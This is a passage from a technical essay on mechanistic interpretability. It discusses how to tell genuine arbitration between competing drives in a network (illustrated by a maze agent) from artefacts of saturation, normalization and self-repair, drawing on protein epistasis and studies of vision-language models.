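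The formula also holds only for small pushes. At a logit of 0, the curve that converts logits to probabilities has no curvature, so the formula predicts no interaction, but two pushes of 2 logits each from there give an interaction of −0.28. The test is worth repeating with interventions half as strong, which should cut each interaction to about a quarter.

Husain and Murugan's main finding is another reason for caution. Some proteins have a soft mode, a way of deforming that takes much less energy than any other. Mutations in such a protein deform it mostly along that mode, even when the sites interact strongly, so the resulting table looks as if it came from independent mutations and a single curve. In their simulations, the tables came closer to rank 1 as the gap between the softest mode and the next one widened. Russo and colleagues add that two soft modes would give a table of rank 2.

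By analogy, a network that passes all the drives through one narrow channel might produce a rank-1 table even if something arbitrated between them earlier. Passing the low-rank test is evidence that a shared curve produces the measured interactions, but it doesn't show that the components before the curve work independently.

### Fitting the curve

Another approach is to estimate the curve from the data and treat whatever it can't explain as specific interaction. *MoCHI*, which presents software for this purpose, reports that the software can correctly distinguish interactions caused by the curve from specific ones, and fit both at the same time, without assuming in advance what causes the curve. One of its demonstrations used 3,072 variants of part of a human gene. Other biologists are less confident, for reasons that came up in a dispute over 20 protein datasets.

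Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that most earlier studies overestimated epistasis, the interaction between mutations. They say some studies measured everything against one reference sequence, which made noise look like interactions, and others did not account well for global curves. They fitted a simple curve together with the effects of the mutations and concluded that the proteins were simpler than they had seemed.

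Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, reply that, apart from the curve, this method is mathematically equivalent to the regressions behind many of the original results. They attribute the disagreement to how each side interprets the coefficients. In their example, two mutations have no effect separately, but together they raise the outcome from 0 to 1. The entire effect is an interaction when measured from the original sequence, but each mutation has an effect of 0.5 when averaged over both states of the other. The percentage of a result attributed to interaction therefore depends on the choice of reference, so reporting all four outputs would be clearer.

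Their objection to the curve itself matters more for networks. In many of the 20 datasets, the measured quantity is already a free energy, and Dupic and colleagues see no biochemical reason to expect another curve on top of it. Fitting one anyway could misrepresent the biology. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because an instrument with a limited range will flatten extreme values on any scale. Carlson and colleagues warn that the wrong curve can lead researchers to infer too much or too little specific epistasis, and Schulte and colleagues say the best way to infer it is still debated.

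An investigator can record the values at every intermediate stage of a network and look for the curve directly, which is much harder to do with a protein. When that isn't practical, one option is to fit the curve on matched inputs without a conflict, then hold it fixed and use it to predict the joint effects on conflict inputs. A gate that acts only during conflicts would then cause prediction errors. If both kinds of input were fitted together, a flexible curve might absorb the gate's effect.

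### The sensitivity-ratio test

The test below checks whether the balance between the drives shifts. It follows from the formulas for the margin and is not an established experimental method.

Let each drive pass through its own curve, f for the cheese drive and h for the corner drive, and let the context add a push k(c) before a final curve g:

m = g(f(a) − h(b) + k(c))

The sensitivity of the margin to a drive is the slope, the change in m per small change in that drive. By the chain rule, the slope for the cheese drive is g′ · f′(a), and the slope for the corner drive is −g′ · h′(b). Dividing the first by the second cancels g′:

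ratio = −f′(a)/h′(b)

The context can make both slopes larger or smaller by moving the sum to a steeper or flatter part of g, but it can't change their ratio as long as a and b stay the same. Under the gate m = wa − (1 − w)b, the slopes are w and −(1 − w), so their ratio, −w/(1 − w), changes with w. It is −1.5 when w = 0.6 and about −0.43 when w = 0.3. Passing the gate's output through a further curve multiplies both slopes by the same number, so saturation after the gate can't hide the change in the ratio.

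Suppose the slopes are 0.8 for the cheese drive and −0.4 for the corner drive in one context. If they fall to 0.1 and −0.05 in another, their ratio stays at −2, and saturation is enough to explain the change. If they become 0.2 and −0.6 instead, the ratio changes to about −0.33. The margin has become less sensitive to the cheese drive and more sensitive to the corner drive, which a shared curve cannot cause.

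This test also doesn't depend on the choice of scale, unlike the simple interaction. When only two outputs are possible and the margin is 0, converting logits to probabilities multiplies both slopes by 0.25, giving 0.2 and −0.1, so their ratio is still −2.

To measure the slopes, an investigator would strengthen and weaken each drive slightly in both contexts and record the margin each time. The units of the two interventions don't matter, as long as the same intervention changes its drive by the same amount in each context. The investigator has to check this earlier in the network, along with the strengths of the drives. If the second context also raised the cheese drive to a flatter part of f, where f′ was half as large, the ratio would halve without any gate. Swapping one object in the maze for another would be a reasonable way to change the context only if measurements showed that both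 drives had stayed the same.

Near saturation the ratio is hard to estimate because both slopes are small. If each slope could be off by 0.03, slopes of 0.8 and −0.4 put the ratio between about −1.8 and −2.2. With slopes of 0.1 and −0.05, the same errors put it between about −0.9 and −6.5. An investigator who has only the second measurement can't tell a shared curve from a moderately strong gate.

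### What can still go wrong

Overshoot can reverse the sign of a push's effect without any arbitration if the margin follows a curve that rises and then falls. Suppose the pushes add to give x, and the margin is g(x) = 4 − (x − 2)². Starting from x = 0, the margin is 0 with no push, 4 with either push of 2 alone, and 0 with both. Each push therefore raises the margin by 4 when applied alone and lowers it by 4 when applied after the other. Very large steering vectors can move a network into the range where the curve falls, so a reversal should also appear with smaller interventions before it counts as evidence of arbitration.

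The ratio test helps here because a shared curve that reverses one drive's effect also reverses the other's. Slopes of 0.8 and −0.4 might become −0.2 and 0.1, but their ratio would still be −2. If a context reversed the effect of only one drive, a shared curve could not explain it.

A changed ratio does not prove that there is a gate, because each drive may saturate separately before the two combine. For example, if the context adds to the input of the cheese drive's own curve, it can reduce that drive's slope from 0.8 to 0.2 while the corner drive's slope stays at −0.4, which changes the ratio from −2 to −0.5. This network violates the derivation's assumption that context enters after the separate curves f and h. Carlson and colleagues consider a related problem in proteins, where mutations affect two hidden traits instead of one. Normalization can also change the ratio, because both drives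 contribute to the divisor they share.

Accidental overlap between features has a similar effect. Networks often use the same units for unrelated purposes, so a unit that responds to the context may also respond slightly to the cheese signal. Let the margin be m = a − b − ReLU(0.5a + c − 2), with the cheese drive a = 3. When c = 0, the input to the ReLU is −0.5, so the unit is off and the slopes for a and b are 1 and −1. When c = 1, the input is 0.5, so the unit is on and the slope for a falls to 0.5. The context has changed the balance between the drives, but perhaps only because two features happened to share a unit. One check is to try contexts unrelated to the choice between cheese and corner. If they change the ratio of the slopes as often and by as much as the relevant contexts do, accidental overlap becomes the more likely explanation.

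The test can also miss real mechanisms. A gate that scales both drives equally, as in m = w(c)(a − b), leaves the ratio at −1, though such a gate wouldn't favour either drive. More seriously, the test misses arbitration by comparison. Under winner-takes-all, with a cheese drive of 3 and a corner drive of 2, the slopes are 1 and 0 in every context, because only the drives' strengths determine the winner. The ratio test holds both drives fixed, so it can't detect this selection. To detect it, the investigator has to vary the drives so that one overtakes the other.

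## Ruling out normalization and compensation

Normalization and compensation can both change the sensitivity ratio without a gate. Compensation can do so because other components may respond when an experimenter weakens a drive. Normalization is easier to check, because an experimenter can hold the divisor fixed and measure again.

### The final rescaling

Language models usually normalize their activations just before they compute the logits. A common method, RMSNorm, divides every activation by

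σ = √((z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²)/d)

where z₁ to z_d are the layer's d activations, and multiplies each result by a learned constant. LayerNorm also subtracts the average activation before dividing, and usually adds a learned bias at the end.

Apart from any bias, the decision margin is a weighted sum of the activations divided by σ. Suppose an intervention adds a large signal unrelated to either move, and this doubles σ. A margin of 1.0 then shrinks to 0.5. If only two moves are available, the probability of the favoured one falls from 73% to 62%, even though the intervention changed neither drive. But σ is always positive, so dividing by it can't make a positive margin negative, and a final rescaling therefore can't change the winner by itself.

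There are two exceptions. A bias is added after the division, so it doesn't shrink with the rest of the margin. If the rescaled part of the margin is 1.0 and the bias contributes −0.7, the margin is 0.3, and doubling σ changes it to 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. A margin that pools several outputs can also change sign. In the earlier example, three "right" outputs with logits of 1 had a combined logit of 2.1, against 1.5 for "up". Tripling every logit would raise "right" to 4.1 and "up" to 4.5.

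Ablation usually makes σ smaller, which enlarges whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the size of this effect. Let S be the scaling factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it. If the margin is m and the removed component contributed d to it, the new margin is

m′ = (S/S′)(m − d)

provided that no other component responds. With m = 10, d = 1 and S/S′ = 1.02, the margin falls to 9.18 instead of 9, so the component looks as if it contributed 0.82. Rushing and Nanda point out that even a 2% change matters when two logits differ by 10, because it is worth 0.2 and a head's own contribution is rarely much above 1. On a conflict input with a margin of 1, the same 2% is worth only 0.02. Final normalization is thus a smaller problem near a tie, which is where most tests for arbitration take place.

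### Normalization earlier in the network

Transformers also normalize the input to each attention layer and each MLP layer (a block of simple units that processes one position at a time). This rescaling can change which drive wins, because the layer adds its output to a running total that has not been rescaled.

Suppose the running total favours the corner by 1, and the next layer adds 1.5 in favour of the cheese, so the cheese wins by 0.5. If an unrelated signal doubles the size of the running total, normalization halves the layer's usual input. A layer that responds in proportion then adds only 0.75 for the cheese. The corner still has its lead of 1, so it wins by 0.25 and the mouse goes there. Units with thresholds can react even more sharply. For example, a unit that switches on at 0.6 is active when its input is 1.0 and silent when normalization cuts that input to 0.5.

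Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a case where an early normalization appears to have weakened an intervention. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model, with one vector at one layer in each run. Without a vector, the model averaged 14.3% on six mathematics benchmarks. A vector at layer 22 raised this to 35.5% and one at layer 25 to 38.2%, but vectors at layers 23 and 24 raised it to only 20.9% and 21.1%.

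To find the cause, they trained new vectors at each step between layers 24 and 25. Performance largely recovered when they inserted the vector just after the normalization at the start of layer 25, so they concluded that passing through this step limits a vector's effect. The location seems well supported, but the reason is less clear, because a vector inserted after the normalization bypasses the division, the learned constants and the running total all at once. An investigator who had tried only layer 24 might have concluded that something was suppressing the vector's effect.

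### Holding the factor fixed

The direct control is to record the normalization factor at every layer and position in the unaltered network, then repeat the intervention using the recorded values. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds the final factor at its original value when measuring each layer's contribution to the logits, because the contributions add exactly only when that factor is constant. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing LayerNorm during ablations for a similar reason.

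In a test of two drives, the normalization factors from the run with neither intervention should be used in all four runs. If the interaction disappears when only the final factor is fixed, the final rescaling explains it. If it disappears only when the earlier factors are fixed too, the cause is in the inputs to the middle layers. Any interaction that remains with all the factors fixed needs another explanation.

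The same control, holding the divisor fixed, corrects the sensitivity-ratio test. In the formula m = (a − b)/√(a² + b² + r²), a is the cheese drive, b is the corner drive, and r is the size of everything else in the layer. When a is 3 and b is 2, the ratio of m's slope in a to its slope in b is −0.69 if r is 1 and −0.96 if r is 10. A context that only increases activity in the rest of the layer would therefore change the ratio without any gate. With the divisor fixed, the ratio is −1 in both contexts.

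The effect of normalization also depends on the kind of ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens (words or pieces of words) where the head contributed most to the correct answer. Replacing the head's output with zeros reduced the scaling factor on all of these tokens. Using an average instead reduced it on 98.75% of them, and using the head's output on unrelated text reduced it on 90.66%. They also ablated another head in the same model, where no attention or MLP layer could respond to the ablation, so only normalization could compensate. Zeroing this head sometimes raised the correct answer's logit even though the head had been supporting that answer.

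If a steering vector doubles the size of the activations, fixing the normalization factors at their old values sends later layers inputs twice as large as usual, and their behaviour may no longer be informative. Fixing the factors could also hide a real mechanism that turns a later layer down by writing a large signal. The control is most convincing for small interventions, where the old and new factors are nearly the same.

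### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

Compensation is harder to rule out, partly because researchers disagree about what it is. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's top answer.

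After a layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, which is called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's score, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the score. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found similar backup heads and suggested that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla showed the effect and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it.

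Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text, in several families of models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct answer's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. In some cases the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

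Rushing and Nanda identified two contributors. One was LayerNorm, which made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers. This estimate is rough because it covers only the tokens where the head contributed most and clips values to between 0% and 100%. They describe it more as a sign that the effect exists than as a precise measurement.

The other contributor was a small number of neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write, much as some attention heads suppress copied words. Suppose one component adds x to a logit, and a later neuron reads that signal and adds −0.7x. Removing the component removes both x and the −0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The neuron appears to have repaired 70% of the damage, but it only stopped cancelling a signal that was no longer there.

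### How a component can change sides

A neuron of this kind can easily be mistaken for an arbiter. For example, a component in the maze agent might add 0.5 to the corner's side of the margin while the cheese signal is intact, but add 0.5 to the cheese's side after an experimenter ablates that signal. The component seems to support whichever drive is losing, which is the sort of context-dependent behaviour that investigators of arbitration look for.

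A simpler explanation is that the component always adds 0.5 in favour of the cheese and subtracts an amount proportional to the cheese signal. Its contribution is then 0.5 when the signal is 0 and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 when the signal is 1. The sign changes even though the component neither compares the drives nor changes how much either counts. Normalization can't cause this sign change at a component's output, because multiplying a contribution by a positive factor never reverses it, so holding the normalization factors fixed would not remove the effect.

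One ablation can't separate these accounts because it shows the component's behaviour in only two states. McGrath and colleagues made a related distinction with a toy model in which a component responds to a signal x. The component either always outputs −x, which they called erasure, or outputs nothing until something disturbs x and then supplies the missing value, which they called self-repair. Ablating x leaves the final output unchanged in both cases. An experimenter can tell the two apart by the component's own output, because only the erasing component is active in the intact network. The two accounts of the component that changes sides are harder to separate because they predict the same behaviour both before and after the ablation, so an experimenter has to test intermediate strengths of the cheese signal.

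### The dose study

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They had four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge short factual statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens (such as "true" and "True") minus the average for the wrong answer's. In each model, giving one or two "core" neurons the activations they had on the partner statement cut the total margin by 53% to 57%.

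The study then placed every possible change to a core neuron on a single scale, the dose λ. Let a(x) be the neuron's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. With the midpoint c = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and the difference Δ = a(x′) − a(x), a dose λ sets the activation to

a(λ) = c − λΔ/2

Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then c = 3 and Δ = −4, so a(λ) = 3 + 2λ. A dose of +1 leaves the activation at 5. A dose of 0 sets it to 3, which carries no information about which statement the model is reading. A dose of −1 sets it to 1, as if the model were reading the partner.

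An ordinary ablation also has a dose on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Setting the example neuron to zero gives a dose of −1.5, which goes beyond a complete swap. If the neuron's two activations had been 1 and −3, setting it to zero would have given a dose of +0.5 and left half of the signal in place. The same ablation can therefore overshoot on one pair of statements and undershoot on another.

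To see how a later component responds, Ahmad and colleagues nested one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core neurons to a chosen dose and record the margin.
2. Run the partner statement with the core at the opposite dose, and record the later component's activation.
3. Return to the original statement with the core still at the chosen dose, give the later component the activation from step 2, and record the margin again.

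The component's contribution E is the first margin minus the second. E is positive if the component supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes that verdict. The core has the same dose in both measurements, so its effect on the margin cancels out.

They found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here `own` is the contribution at dose zero, when the core carries no information about the answer, and γ is the change in the contribution per unit of dose. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight, because it opposes the core in the intact network and stops as the core's signal fades. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

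The tests covered 81 "directions" after the core. Most were single neurons and the rest were parts of attention heads or MLP layers, all chosen because their weights promote or suppress words connected with truth. The slope γ was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for other components, since the selection was narrow. A statistic computed from the weights alone, which measures how closely a component's input weights match the core's output, predicted which slopes would be large but not their signs.

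### A line or a switch

The table below compares a counterweight that has own = 0.5 and γ = −1 with a backup that switches on once the dose falls below zero.

| Dose of the core's signal | Counterweight | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| +½ | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 (no information) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −½ | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| −1 (complete swap) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Intermediate doses distinguish the counterweight from the switch, because the counterweight changes by the same amount at every step while the switch stays flat and then jumps. Comparing only the intact network with a complete swap would show the same change in both cases, from −0.5 to 1.5.

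Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½ and compared them with the line's predictions. The held-out R², the share of variation in the new measurements that the lines explained, was 0.65 for Mistral, 0.80 for Gemma, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.91 for Llama. These fits allowed own to differ between true and false statements. When own had the same value for both, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each component's average.

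The responses are smooth but not perfectly straight. A slightly curved line through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error of a straight one, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test doesn't favour a straight line over other smooth curves. Most of the responses level off beyond a dose of −1, and many of the zero crossings also happen there. The study compares predicted and observed crossings for 53 components, of which only 21 cross zero within the range of doses that natural inputs produce.

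Averaging could also make abrupt switches look like a linear response. Suppose the backup in the table switches on at a different dose for each pair of statements, with the thresholds spread evenly between +1 and −1. At dose zero, half of the pairs have switched, so the average contribution is halfway between −0.5 and 1.5, or 0.5. The averages at the other doses also match the counterweight's column. The held-out test doesn't exclude this possibility because it used averages over hundreds of pairs. Plotting each pair separately would show whether its response jumps or changes linearly.

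### Why the 2024 and 2026 accounts differ

Ahmad and colleagues present their result as a single explanation for self-repair, although Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely. They also give normalization a much smaller role than Rushing and Nanda did. In an audit of one counterweight in each of three models, with 50 pairs of statements per model, final normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in a counterweight's contribution, and at most 0.6% within the natural range of doses. Gemma's counterweight shows why the share is so small. Its contribution on true statements went from −1.42 in the intact network to +0.47 after a complete swap, and scaling by a positive factor cannot change a number's sign.

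The 4.5% and the 30% from 2024 measure different quantities. Rushing and Nanda removed heads, which tends to shrink the activations, so normalization enlarges everything that remains. They expressed the repair as a share of the removed head's contribution to a single logit. The dose study replaced one natural value with another, which is less likely to shrink the activations, and measured the change in a later component's contribution to a margin. Ahmad and colleagues say that their audit doesn't carry over to deletions, for which they still hold the normalization factor fixed. The audit also covers only the final normalization, so an earlier one could still contribute to a component's response.

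Their explanation for the noise is plausible but seems incomplete. If an ablation's dose varies between prompts, the measured repair will vary even when γ is constant. But in one experiment by Rushing and Nanda, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Uneven doses would change how much a given neuron responds, but they don't obviously explain why different neurons respond on different text. It seems safer to conclude that counterweights explain much of the self-repair on one task than that they explain all of it.

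The only evidence beyond that task comes from a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes a sentence with the right one of two names. Of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach there, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Neither task involves competing drives. A counterweight opposes the core, but much of its opposition comes from the core's own signal, so an experimenter can't treat the two as drives that vary independently.

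### From one drive to two

Even so, the law predicts that in a conflict, a counterweight that responds only to the cheese drive will make that drive look weaker without creating an interaction. A backup that responds in proportion to the loss has the same effect. If the cheese drive is a, the corner drive is b, and the counterweight contributes −0.4a, the margin is 0.6a − b. Removing a cheese drive of 3 then lowers the margin by 1.8, with or without the corner drive.

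Compensation produces an interaction when a component responds to both drives and its response is nonlinear. Suppose the cheese drive has strength a = 3, the corner drive has strength b = 2, and a backup adds 2 in favour of the cheese whenever a + b falls below 4. The margin in favour of the cheese is 1 in the intact network, 0 without the cheese drive, 5 without the corner drive and 2 without either. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 5 + 2 = −2, even though the backup responds only to the total, not to which drive is stronger.

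The dose study found an interaction between core neurons that support the same verdict, so there is nothing to arbitrate between them. In models with two such neurons, changing both at once at low doses altered the later components by more than the sum of the separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the separate tests fixing only one neuron, which leaves the other free to carry part of the signal. An investigator who has found only some of the components behind a drive should expect similar interactions.

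Fixing a suspected compensator at its original activation shows whether the interaction depends on it, but not whether it is a compensator or an arbiter, because fixing an arbiter would also remove the interaction. A dose experiment could provide more evidence. In the maze agent, it could move the cheese signal in steps from its value in a conflict maze to its value in the same maze without cheese, while recording the suspected component's contribution to the margin. A dose of −1 would then mean no cheese, not an opposite signal.

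The experimenter would repeat the series with a stronger corner drive. If γ is −1 both times, the component responds to the cheese signal in the same way regardless of the corner drive's strength, as a simple counterweight would. If γ changes from −1 to −0.3, the component's response to the cheese signal depends on the corner drive. That would rule out a simple counterweight, but not saturation inside the component.

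## Testing for a component that changes the weight of each drive

A component is a candidate for arbitration if its response to the cheese signal depends on the corner drive. It may simply add its own amount to the score of one move, or it may change how much other components' contributions count, which is what an arbitration circuit does.

### Three components with the same effect

Suppose that a component sends the maze agent to the corner at a fork where the margin is −0.5, and that removing the component raises the margin to 1. Three quite different components could do this when the cheese drive is 3 and the corner drive is 2:

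- A voter adds 1.5 directly to the corner's side.
- A relay passes extra corner signal to later components, which raises the corner drive from 2 to 3.5.
- A weight-changer lowers the cheese drive's weight from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the corner drive's from 0.4 to 0.7.

The table shows what an investigator would measure before and after removing each one.

| Measurement | Voter | Relay | Weight-changer |
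|---|---|---|---|
| Component's direct effect on the margin | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Later components' contribution for the cheese | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 0.9 → 1.8 |
| Later components' contribution for the corner | −2 → −2 | −3.5 → −2 | −1.4 → −0.8 |
| Ratio of sensitivities to the two drives | −1 → −1 | −1 → −1 | −0.43 → −1.5 |

The direct effect identifies the voter. The later contributions separate the relay from this weight-changer, but they would not in every case. A component that only raised the corner drive's weight from 1 to 1.75 would change the corner's contribution from −2 to −3.5, as the relay does. The sensitivity ratio, used above to check for saturation, would still distinguish the two, because removing the component would change the ratio from −0.57 to −1.

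If part of a push on the corner drive passes through the relay, removing the relay also removes that part of the push, so the ratio changes even though no drive's weight has changed. To avoid this, the experimenter can measure both sensitivities with the candidate's output frozen at its recorded value, then again with it frozen at zero. Any change in the ratio then comes from the candidate's own output. The checks on normalization and separate saturation still apply.

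### Direct and indirect effects

Direct logit attribution is the usual way to measure a head's direct effect. It multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix, which converts the network's final activations into logits, to show how much the head raises or lowers each logit. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies this method to a network that places digits in a grid. Some heads lower the logits of digits already present in the part of the grid they attend to and raise the logits of absent digits, so they are voters.

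A component can be important even if its direct effect is small. In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), one head contributed less than 1% of the output directly, yet removing it reduced the contributions of later heads.

*Directional Routing in Transformers* (2026) offers a comparison with a known gate, since its transformer has built-in routing weights. On a prompt about the capital of France, setting all these weights to zero lowered the logit of "Paris" from +4.73 to −6.21. Removing the main head that moves the answer into place raised the probability of "Paris" to 1.22 times its normal value. A network can therefore depend heavily on its routing weights even when it depends very little on any one head. But zeroing the weights broke the answer instead of shifting the balance between two rivals, so a large effect of this kind shows only that the network needs its routing.

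The second measurement is the candidate's effect on later components. An experimenter removes the candidate, recomputes each later component's direct effect, and checks which of those components transmit the change. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) makes this check by repeating an intervention on a neuron while holding one later head at its original value, which stops the effect from passing through that head. If removing the candidate raises the margin by 1.5 when the later head is free to change and by 0.5 when it is held fixed, two-thirds of the effect passes through that head.

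A later component can also depend on a candidate that does not act on it directly. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaced the output of the first block in language models of three sizes, and a later head paid less attention to a repeated word. Sending the change through only the direct route to that head reproduced none of this effect, so the change must have reached the head through components in between. A drop in a later group's contribution is therefore evidence that the group depends on the candidate, but the candidate may act directly on something else.

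### Heads that favour the requested source

Most experiments on this distinction have used vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL images with false captions, such as a dog labelled as a cat, and asked it what either the image showed or the caption said. They then multiplied the output of one attention head at a time by a constant. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the constant was 10, for images from the dataset they had used to find the heads.

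| Amplified head | Asked about the image | Asked about the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Router head | +3.5 | +6.3 |
| Image-promotion head | +4.6 | −31.0 |
| Caption-promotion head | −18.3 | +10.3 |

The promotion heads behave like voters, since each favours one source whatever the question. The router head favours the requested source, as a weight-changer would. But a voter that acted after the model had settled on a source could produce the same pattern, because it would write the requested answer under both questions and amplifying it would help with both. The router head is in layer 11 of 28, which is early for writing an answer, but measuring its direct effect would be better evidence than its position. In one test on bird colours, however, amplifying the router head lowered accuracy on captions by 4.9 points.

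A change in which drive wins is even weaker evidence. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed models odd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, with a sentence that invites the ordinary ending ("moon"). They picked the 20 heads that most favoured the ordinary word and the 20 that most favoured the word matching the image, so they selected heads for promoting an answer, not for changing the weight of a drive. In LLaVA-NeXT, reducing the image-favouring heads' attention to the image and increasing the other heads' attention to the text raised the share of ordinary answers from 27% to 74%. The opposite edit lowered it to 16%. The experimenters set these attention weights themselves, so the result doesn't show that any component of the model sets them to settle a conflict.

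### Recoloured objects and two questions

The most detailed attempt to find such a component is by Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*. They used 469 images of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and excluded two because the original and altered colours overlapped. They asked five models from three families two questions about each image, such as what colour this strawberry is and what colour a strawberry usually is. The image stayed the same, so any difference between the two runs came from the question.

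On images with the original colours, the models answered the second question correctly at least 91% of the time. On the recoloured images, their accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, mostly because they gave the colour shown in the image. Lietzow and colleagues analysed only the images for which a model had answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 images per model.

This is a conflict between sources of information rather than motives, since a model that answers "blue" isn't drawn to blue as the mouse is drawn to cheese. The question also specifies which source the model should use, whereas the mouse has no instruction to prefer the cheese or the corner. A selector found here would be a mechanism for following an instruction, and a network with competing goals might not contain anything like it.

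### Patching in both directions

To find the heads involved, Lietzow and colleagues patched each head's output at the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In one direction, they put the head's output from the visual question into a run on the knowledge question. In the other, they did the reverse. They scored each patch by how much of the difference between the two runs it restored:

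R = (m_patched − m_target)/(m_source − m_target)

Here m is the logit of the object's usual colour minus the logit of the colour in the image. The target run receives the patch, and the source run supplies it. A score of 0 means the patch did not change m, and a score of 1 means it moved m to its value in the source run.

The study also reports flip rates, which can differ between directions even when the scores are equal. Suppose the margin is 2 under the knowledge question and −6 under the visual question, and a head scores 0.3 in both directions. Each patch then moves the margin by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The knowledge run's answer flips because its margin goes from 2 to −0.4, while the visual run keeps its answer because its margin only goes from −6 to −3.6.

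Something like this may have happened in the experiment. The study describes its "promoting" heads as having high restoration scores in both directions, yet patching such heads one at a time flipped 26.9–74.0% of knowledge-based answers but 0–2.6% of vision-based ones. The low accuracy on the knowledge question also suggests that when the model did answer with the usual colour, the margin was often narrow.

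### What the ablation showed

Lietzow and colleagues combined the two restoration scores into a single measure and kept the heads more than two standard deviations from the average. This selected 2.5–4.8% of each model's heads. The same cut-off would select about 4.6% of values in a normal distribution, so the percentages alone are a poor measure of how concentrated the mechanism is. The selected heads also include "suppressing" heads, whose patches pushed the answer away from the source run's. The promoting heads alone make up 1.6–3.8% of each model's heads.

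The stronger evidence comes from setting the output of all the promoting heads to zero at the last position.

| Model | Promoting heads | Knowledge-based answers flipped | Vision-based answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

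Across the five models, ablating the promoting heads flipped 68–96% of knowledge-based answers but only 0.8–7.5% of vision-based ones. Ablating the suppressing heads, which were fewer in every model, flipped at most 19.2% of knowledge-based answers. The promoting heads are therefore necessary for most knowledge-based answers.

The effect was concentrated in some models and spread out in others. One head in PaliGemma 3B flipped 58.7% of knowledge-based answers by itself, but no single head in Qwen-VL 7B flipped more than 9.4%. Testing heads only one at a time would have missed most of the mechanism in Qwen-VL 7B.

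### Routing heads and writing heads

To identify the heads that directly promote an answer, Lietzow and colleagues subtracted each head's output under the knowledge question from its output under the visual question and converted the difference into logits. In every model, the altered colour ranked among the top 20 words for more than 80% of images in a few late heads, which the study calls writing heads. The colour almost never ranked that high in most of the other selected heads, although removing them affected the answer. The study calls the earlier heads in this second group routing heads.

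This is a version of the first measurement. It is good evidence that the late heads vote, but weaker evidence about the routing heads, which could be either relays or weight-changers. The top-20 rule can also miss a head that favours one colour over the other without moving either into the top 20.

The heads' attention patterns differed between model families. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads put on average 19 to 24 percentage points less of their attention on the image under the knowledge question than under the visual one, and more on the text. In PaliGemma, the heads put 50–90% of their attention on the image under both questions, so the study concludes that their routing comes from changes in the information they read.

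The shift in Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT is the study's best evidence of reweighting, since a head that attends less to the image will probably pass on less visual information. But removing these heads left the vision-based answers almost intact, so visual information must be able to reach the output by other routes. The study doesn't measure whether the routing heads change how much those routes affect the output.

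In PaliGemma, the selection may happen before these heads. If a head's attention stays the same but its output changes, some earlier component must have changed the information it reads. The heads may also attend to different parts of the image under the two questions, which a measure of total attention over the whole image would not reveal.

### Selector or default

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that vision is the default and that knowledge has to override it. The asymmetry fits this conclusion, but it could also arise without a selector. Let k be the strength of the signal for the usual colour and v the strength of the signal for the colour in the image.

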